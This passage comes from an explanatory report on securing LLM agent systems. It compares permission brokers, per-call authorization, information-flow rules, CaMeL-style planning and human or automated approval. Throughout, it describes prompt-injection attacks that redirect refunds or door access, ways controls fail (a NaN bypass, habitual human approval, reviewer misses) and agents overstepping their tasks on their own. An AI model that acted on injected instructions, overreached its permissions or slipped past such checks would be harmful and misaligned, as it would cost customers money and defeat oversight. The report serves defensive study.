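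A good specification also doesn't guarantee safe use. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers, which found that over 40% offered tools without authentication. All 119 OAuth-enabled servers tested in the survey had at least one flaw in how they used OAuth.

#### How a broker narrows permissions

Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker, a program that stands between the agents and their tools. It works as follows:

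1. The user logs in, and the broker issues a token listing what the user has authorised for this task.
2. When one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new token that covers only the new subtask. The token expires soon and works only for the agent that receives it.
3. The receiving agent sends its tool calls through the broker. The broker checks that the token is genuine and current, belongs to that agent and covers the requested action.
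4. The broker records the chain of delegation. If someone withdraws a token, the tokens derived from it stop working too.

If P₀ is what the user authorised and Pₙ is the permission after n handovers, then

P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Pₙ

and no agent in the chain can have more than the user authorised at the start.

The service clerk's ordinary permissions don't cover invoices, so P₀ needs a narrow exception for her. The pump company can authorise a duplicate-charge check on a complaint assigned to her. The finance agent's token then covers that check, but she still can't access the invoice store.

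Dantuluri and Sundi tested the broker in 2,000 randomly generated scenarios in a simulated company with 8,100 combinations of tools and resources. A compromised agent could reach all 8,100 with a shared bearer token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker, exactly those covered by the subtask it had received. The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens.

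The average of 1.5 reflects the size of the subtasks in the simulation, and a real company might assign larger ones. The average didn't depend on the size of the company, which is the more useful result. The protection assumes that an attacker can't impersonate an agent. When the researchers let an attacker present the victim's identity, the stolen token worked.

They report that the broker blocked the confused-deputy attack in their tests, but it can block only actions that the task's permission doesn't cover. If the mail agent has permission to write to a customer, the broker will let it send that customer a false promise of a refund. The role-limited tools that Paul and Nandy tested had the same weakness.

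Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They did not release the broker, connect it to the frameworks they examined or test it with a live model. The results support the design in principle, but they don't show how well it would work in daily use.

### What the limits cost

The permission checks take very little time. The broker needed about 2.6 microseconds to check a call and 5.4 to issue a new token, so a request with 15 tool calls and four handovers would need about 61 microseconds (15 × 2.6 + 4 × 5.4). These times are too short to include a trip to another server. If every check and handover added a 5-millisecond trip, the total would be about 95 milliseconds, which is still small for a task that takes several seconds.

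The extra agents will probably cause more delay than the checks. Each delegation takes two model calls, one for the supervisor to write the request and one for the receiving agent to reply. If each call takes two seconds, four delegations add 16 seconds unless some can run at the same time.

Administration is the larger burden. AWS acknowledges that no single least-privilege policy suits every project, because the permissions needed to deploy a project depend on its resources. Developers therefore have to write and test the roles, then revise them as the agents change. Network limits add work too. According to AWS, a harness in a private network can't start sessions unless the developer has set up certain private connections.

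AWS offers a tool that drafts policies from the permissions an agent has used. This saves time, but a policy drafted from an ordinary month's log may omit permissions needed for a task that runs only at the end of the year. An agent may also accumulate permissions it no longer needs, because developers tend to add them with each new tool and seldom remove the old ones. AWS recommends regular reviews for this reason.

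The limits also prevent some legitimate work. Suppose a customer paid once under an old company name and once under a new one. A check restricted to the current account would find no duplicate, so a finance employee would have to compare the two accounts by hand. The scoped system also couldn't tell a manager whether customers with overdue bills file more complaints without a new tool or a temporary permission that covers both stores. Dantuluri and Sundi did not measure how many such tasks their broker would block. Dividing the tools can also cause errors, as when agents in Malla and Siby's teams wrongly concluded that they lacked a tool.

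### When one agent is better than several

If the supervisor relays text freely, a group of agents has the same effective authority as one agent with all their tools. The group also gives an attacker more messages to exploit, and each agent sees less of the context that might reveal an attack. Three of the four models that Malla and Siby tested leaked session data more often in a team than alone, so dividing work among agents is not enough to protect data.

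A single agent is also easier to scope, because it has one set of instructions, one record of tool calls and no handovers to secure. Separate credentials for each tool can still keep the invoice check from using the mail tool's permissions. But any text the agent reads can influence how it uses all its tools, so it should not read customers' tickets if it can also search all the invoices and send mail to any address.

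Separate agents are worth the trouble when software can enforce the boundary between them. The pump company might need only two. One would read tickets and manuals and show its answers only to the clerk. The other would receive a complaint number and have three tools: the duplicate-charge check, an interpreter for that customer's invoice lines, and a mail tool that automatically uses the address in the customer's account. Because this agent never reads the ticket, instructions in the ticket can't reach it unless the clerk pastes them into her request.

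The second agent would still fail the Rule of Two, because it could read instructions that the customer had put in a delivery note, has access to private data, and can send mail. But it could leak only that customer's own invoices, and only to him.

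## What should be checked each time an agent uses a capability?

Limits set in advance reduce what a manipulated agent can do, but they don't determine whether a particular use of a tool is legitimate. An agent that is allowed to issue refunds can still send one to a thief. Software outside the model therefore has to check individual calls, and in a few cases a person should decide.

### One refund call

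Suppose the pump company gives an agent a refund tool that takes an order number, an amount and the account to pay. Hidden instructions in a customer's ticket lead the agent to refund $480 on order 7312 to an account the attacker controls.

Capability gating means deciding in advance which tools an agent can see and call. The company could have stopped this refund by withholding the tool, but the agent needs it for ordinary complaints. The software around the agent may also check the call's arguments against the tool's schema. This call passes because the order number is an integer, the amount is numeric, and the account number has the right number of digits.

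Per-call authorization means that software outside the model decides whether to allow a particular call, given its actual arguments. Here the software would look up order 7312, find which account paid for it, and reject the refund because the two accounts differ. This check doesn't rely on detecting the injection, so it would also stop the refund if the model had made a mistake or if someone had tampered with the model before the company installed it.

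### What three agent toolkits check by default

Mellafe Zuvic examined the public source code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, two general frameworks for building agents, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic looked for fixed rules that, by default, allow or block a proposed call based on its argument values before the tool runs. All three had capability gating, but none had this per-call authorization by default.

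- LangChain and LangGraph find the tool by the name the model gives, usually check the form of the input, and run it. Developers can attach functions that observe the call, but these do not serve as a mandatory veto.
- LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists. If it doesn't, the model gets a "not found" result, and the framework doesn't treat the request as a security event.
- The Stripe toolkit restricts the agent to a list of actions, and the company's Stripe key can restrict it further. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards whatever amount, customer or redirect address the model supplied.

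The audit covered particular versions of public code, so it would have missed any checks on Stripe's own servers. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't call the gaps vulnerabilities, because these frameworks leave authorization to the developer. But a company that gives an agent a payment tool and relies on the defaults has built a confused deputy, a program that can be tricked into misusing its authority.

A small demonstration confirmed this for LangChain. It replaced the model's output with a fixed call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain's normal process carried out the change in a simulated payment system. A companion test on LlamaIndex had the same result. These tests show what the frameworks do with a bad call, but not how often models produce one, which the comparison of 27 models addressed.

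### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic built ScopeGate to fill the gap. It sits between the model and the tools, uses no language model, and applies these checks in order:

1. Scope. The company's policy must name the tool.
2. Authorization. Each restricted argument, such as an account number, must be on a list of permitted values.
3. Money ceiling. The amount must be a finite number between zero and a set maximum.
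4. Idempotency. For tools that require it, trusted software must have supplied an idempotency key, a label that lets a payment system recognise a repeated request.
5. Default deny. ScopeGate allows only calls that pass every check, and it treats any error as a denial.

An earlier version of the code rejected a refund if the amount exceeded the ceiling. Computer arithmetic has a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for which that comparison is always false, so a refund of NaN dollars passed. The current version requires the amount to be a finite number within the range.

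The attacker's refund would fail at the authorization check, provided the list of accounts comes from outside the model. If an agent could change the list after reading an e-mail, an attacker would have it add an account first. Mellafe Zuvic therefore excludes any policy value derived from a model's output, even a list that a model drafted before the system went live.

ScopeGate denied all 48 prepared bypass attempts, which used altered spellings, invisible characters, wrong data types and missing keys. In an adaptive test, a GLM-5.2 model was given the reasons for earlier denials. In 40 tries, it produced 29 unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate denied them all. Of the other 11 tries, nine were malformed and two were legitimate. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls.

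These samples are small. Even if the 29 calls were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of almost 10% (1 − 0.05^(1/29) ≈ 0.098). By the same calculation, ten legitimate calls without a refusal are compatible with a false-denial rate of about 26%. A single author also designed the control, the policy and the tests. The design is more convincing than the test results, because no wording can make a fixed comparison pass an account that isn't on its list. The remaining risk comes from programming errors like the NaN bug and from gaps in the policy.

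The published rules have gaps. Each list checks one argument in isolation, so a refund to another genuine customer's account would pass even though that customer never placed the order. The ceiling applies to each call separately, so ten refunds of $490 would pass a $500 limit if each had its own key. The pump company could add rules that check the order's records and earlier refunds. It could also remove the account argument and have the tool always repay the account that paid.

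### Checking a call to a code interpreter

An allowlist works for account numbers because the company knows which accounts exist, and paying one means the same thing every time. It doesn't work for a code interpreter, because nobody can list all the useful programs in advance.

Allowing programs by name doesn't solve the problem either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approving a routine command like `python3 setup.py` authorizes whatever code setup.py contains. An agent that can edit the file can therefore change what the approved command does.

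The company can instead check the conditions under which a program runs. For a duplicate-charge complaint, software outside the model could enforce these rules:

- Inputs: every attached file belongs to the customer whose complaint is open.
- Destination: the result goes only to the agent handling that complaint, and it contains only order numbers and amounts.
- Role: the session has no execution role, or only the one approved for this task.
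- Duration: the program stops after two minutes, and the session closes with the complaint.

The software can decide all four without understanding the program. The rule about the result's form also prevents a program from copying a customer's hidden instructions into the next agent's context. But a program that falsely reports a duplicate charge would satisfy every rule. If a refund depends on the answer, the refund tool needs a check that doesn't rely on the program, such as a lookup in the billing system.

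### Rules about what influenced a call

An information-flow policy allows or blocks an action based on which sources influenced it. ScopeGate's rules don't include this check, so a permitted refund goes through whether a clerk or a stranger's ticket prompted it.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, developed a system called SEAgent that does take influence into account. They define privilege escalation as any agent action beyond the minimum needed to fulfil the user's request. If T_q is the smallest set of tool calls and messages that would fulfil request q, then action τ is an escalation when

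τ ∉ T_q

The arguments count as part of the action, so a refund to the wrong account is an escalation even when the request required a refund.

No one can normally write down T_q before the agent starts work, so SEAgent approximates it with labels and rules. Developers label each part of the system:

| Part | What the labels record |
|---|---|
| Tool | Whether it acts on local, external or physical things; whether it reads, writes or executes; how sensitive the operation is; whether its results are trusted; whether they are personal |
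| Agent | Whether it comes from a verified source |
| Knowledge base | Whether its contents are verified, and whether they are personal |

While the agents work on a request, SEAgent builds a graph of influences. The user, agents, tool calls and knowledge bases are its points, and an arrow joins two of them when information passes from one to the other. For a double-charge complaint at the pump company, part of the graph would be

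ticket store → support agent → supervisor → analysis agent → code interpreter

SEAgent's rule against poisoned retrieval blocks a tool call if a path leads to it from an unverified knowledge base and the tool's sensitivity isn't low. The rule applies no matter how many agents are on the path, and even if one of them rewords the ticket, which can hide an attack from a supervisor.

SEAgent applies a similar rule to unverified agents. It also blocks sensitive writing or execution after a tool returns unverified outside content, and blocks e-mail after a tool returns highly sensitive personal data.

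#### How well SEAgent worked

Ji and colleagues adapted InjecAgent, a benchmark of injection attacks, by placing the malicious instructions in retrieved documents. The undefended agent carried out 49.67% of attacks aimed at financial harm, 58.29% of those aimed at data security and 80.00% of those aimed at physical harm. With SEAgent, the rate was 0% in all three groups.

The rule blocked a call in 53%, 56% and 79% of these cases respectively, close to the undefended agent's failure rates. The model was evidently still following the planted instructions, and SEAgent stopped the resulting calls. The rule itself nearly guarantees the zeros, because if the labels are right, it blocks any sensitive call after retrieval from an unverified store, whatever the planted text says.

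The experiment assumed that the labels were right, after a language model proposed them and people corrected its mistakes. If the pump company wrongly labelled its ticket store as verified, the retrieval rule would never apply to it. SEAgent also allows any call that no rule matches, so a developer who forgets a rule gets no protection. ScopeGate denies such calls.

In a test on ordinary tasks, SEAgent wrongly blocked two of the tasks that needed three or more tools, about 5% of them. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia before trying to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling the Wikipedia tool as trusted in practice. But strangers can edit Wikipedia, so that label would prevent these false alarms but also remove the protection.

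There is less evidence for groups of agents. Ji and colleagues tested the confused-deputy defence in a case study where a search agent with malicious instructions asked a smart-lock agent to open the front door. SEAgent blocked the request because developers had labelled the search agent as unverified. The pump company would presumably label its own agents as verified, so it would rely on the ticket store's label instead.

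Ji and colleagues also measured how well groups of agents completed travel and mortgage tasks with SEAgent. Overall success on the mortgage tasks rose from 52% to 63%. But language models simulated the tools, so the researchers skipped the labels and policy enforcement. The result may reflect SEAgent's handling of memory, but it doesn't show how many legitimate tasks the rules would block when agents work in a group.

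#### The rule at the pump company

The pump company should label its ticket store as unverified because any customer can write to it. If it also labels the code interpreter as moderately sensitive, SEAgent will block the analysis agent whenever a retrieved ticket has influenced the agent's instructions. A clerk's question about a double charge normally starts with a ticket, so the rule would block the legitimate comparison as well as the attack. The e-mail rule could also block the reply if the company labelled its invoice search as highly sensitive and personal.

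The graph causes this problem because it records that a ticket could have influenced a call, which is much easier to establish than whether it did. The company has several ways to make the rule usable:

- It can give the interpreter low sensitivity while the interpreter has no network access or execution role. SEAgent's labels are fixed, so a developer who later adds a role has to remember to change the label.
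- It can keep the ticket's text off the path by having software pass on only the complaint number. This suits standard complaints but not questions that depend on what the customer wrote.
- It can ask an employee instead of blocking the call. SEAgent can show the path and explain the risk, and the employee can allow the call once.

SEAgent's prompt also lets the user allow the pattern permanently. A clerk who did so to get through a routine complaint would exempt later tickets that took the same path, including an attacker's.

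### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, fixes the sequence of actions before any untrusted text can influence it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A special interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
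3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, a quarantined model extracts it. This model has no tools, and its answer becomes the value of a variable.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the call, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies it.

At the pump company, the plan might be to fetch a ticket, extract the order number, look up the invoices, compare them and draft a reply. If the ticket contained an instruction to mail out every invoice, the quarantined model might follow it in its answer, but it could not add a step to the plan. This separation also makes the system less flexible. If the customer also reported a leaking seal, a plan that dealt only with charges would not cover the leak until someone made another request.

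The tags also allow more precise rules than a sandbox can apply. If a sandbox allows e-mail, a manipulated agent can send confidential data in an ordinary-looking message. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends using CaMeL together with a sandbox, because CaMeL can block a message based on where its contents came from.

#### Corrupted arguments

Ji and colleagues object that an attacker can still corrupt the arguments of a correct plan. In their test, a homeowner asked CaMeL to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added instructions with a different ID to that message. CaMeL carried out the planned steps in the right order and gave the attacker access.

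According to Nikolaou and colleagues, the original CaMeL paper had already shown that isolating the planner may not prevent an attacker from manipulating the data passed to a correctly chosen tool. CaMeL uses tags and policies for that reason. Ji and colleagues describe the two models and the fixed plan in their account of the attack, but they mention no policy on where the ID could come from. The attack is therefore good evidence that isolation is insufficient, but weak evidence that CaMeL fails with a suitable policy.

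Writing the policy is difficult, though, because a tag shows where a value came from but not whether it is correct. A rule against using IDs from messages would have stopped the attacker but also rejected the daughter's real ID, which the homeowner had asked the system to take from a message.

An independent record can sometimes show whether an extracted value is the right one. If a ticket leads the quarantined model to extract another customer's order number, the pump company can check whether the order belongs to the customer who filed the ticket. The homeowner had no such record of his daughter's ID, so he would have had to check it himself.

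#### Checking the whole plan

Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT to check a CaMeL plan before any tool runs. It maps the paths the plan could take and checks them against rules that cover more than one step. For example, the pump company could require that no refund occur until the duplicate-charge check has run. If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT returns it to the planner as a counterexample so the planner can write a better plan.

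CaMeLoT also marks values by origin, and a value calculated from several others inherits the least trusted origin. A reply that combined a verified price with text from a ticket would count as untrusted. CaMeLoT is deliberately cautious about repeated steps and may reject some safe plans. It can't replace the checks at each call, because some facts, such as the actual amount of a refund, may not exist until the plan runs.

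### When to ask a person

Human approval is most useful when a fixed rule can't determine whether an action should be allowed and the action would be hard to undo. At the pump company, such actions could include paying a new account, sending invoices to an address that isn't in the customer's record, or deleting a document. Searching a manual would not need approval, nor would running a program that has no network access and no role.

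Asking for human approval more often quickly becomes impractical. If the company handles 200 complaints a day and each takes 15 tool calls, a prompt for every call would produce 3,000 prompts a day. At ten seconds each, answering them would take more than eight hours. If fixed rules handled the routine calls and 2% of complaints needed one human decision each, a person would answer only four prompts a day.

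#### Habitual approval

People who see many prompts tend to stop reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own systems at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also comparing them with an automated reviewer that it sells as part of the product.

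*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found a similar problem among 113 people who did not work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant that proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action still allowed 40% of those seven. Some were fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of participants allowed. Excluding that call, participants still allowed about 32% of the overreaching actions, including reading bank transactions and private messages. The assistant overstepped on its own, so the study did not measure how people respond to prompt injection.

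Letting users write rules in advance did not help. Another group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they still let through about 60% of the excessive actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the assistant's requests. Standing rules can also be too broad. Anthropic reports that many users of its coding agent have rules that let it run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows any command.

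Software practitioners admit to some of the same habits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 practitioners about permission requests. About a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved requests by default. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. These are self-reports, so the real level of care may be lower.

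#### What the approver should see

A prompt that asks only "Allow this action?" leaves people guessing, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes. Showing the raw command helps people with technical knowledge, but it usually doesn't help anyone else. For a refund, the pump company's clerk should see:

- her original request
- the customer, the order and the amount
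- the account that will receive the money, and the account that paid for the order
- where the receiving account number came from, such as the text of a ticket
- whether the company can reverse the payment

Software should take these facts from the actual call and the company's records, because a manipulated agent could describe the attacker's account as the customer's new bank details. For a code interpreter, the clerk needs to know which files the program will read, what it can change and where the result will go, because most clerks would learn very little from reading the program itself.

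Users should also be able to specify whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach, as Salerno and colleagues recommend. If the clerk rejects a $480 refund to a new account, the agent should not be able to try two refunds of $240. They also advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because users may approve requests when they are tired.

Approving a plan may prompt more thought than approving each step. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, though they may reject a plan because it is inefficient rather than unsafe. Users approving a plan also can't check tool-call arguments that the agent will discover later, such as the ID in the homeowner's message.

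#### Automated reviewers

Anthropic's coding agent can now send tool calls to a separate model for approval instead of to a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the reviewer's decision, and instructions in a web page don't reach the reviewer directly. However, the reviewer can't always determine whether the agent found an argument in a call in a reliable source or invented it.

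Groups of agents need extra checks because a supervisor's instruction looks to the receiving agent like a user's request. Anthropic's reviewer therefore checks the task when one agent delegates it to another, and reviews the receiving agent's actions before that agent returns its result. An employee approving a message from the pump company's mail agent likewise needs to see the clerk's request as well as the supervisor's.

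In the experiment with paid testers, the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught six that it missed, so adding their review would have raised that share by less than one percentage point. An earlier test used 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, and the reviewer missed 17%. It often recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that something the user had said authorised the action. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls.

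The reviewer's value against prompt injection is less clear. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models with the reviewer on. But only 0.09% succeeded with it off, which left little room for improvement, and the attacks had been optimised against an older model. The reviewer is itself a language model, so an attacker may be able to find a call that it misjudges.

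Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. At the pump company, fixed rules could reject any refund larger than the customer's payment, and an automated reviewer could screen the less predictable calls. An employee who receives only four requests a day would then have time to phone the customer at the number already on file before the company sends money to a new account.
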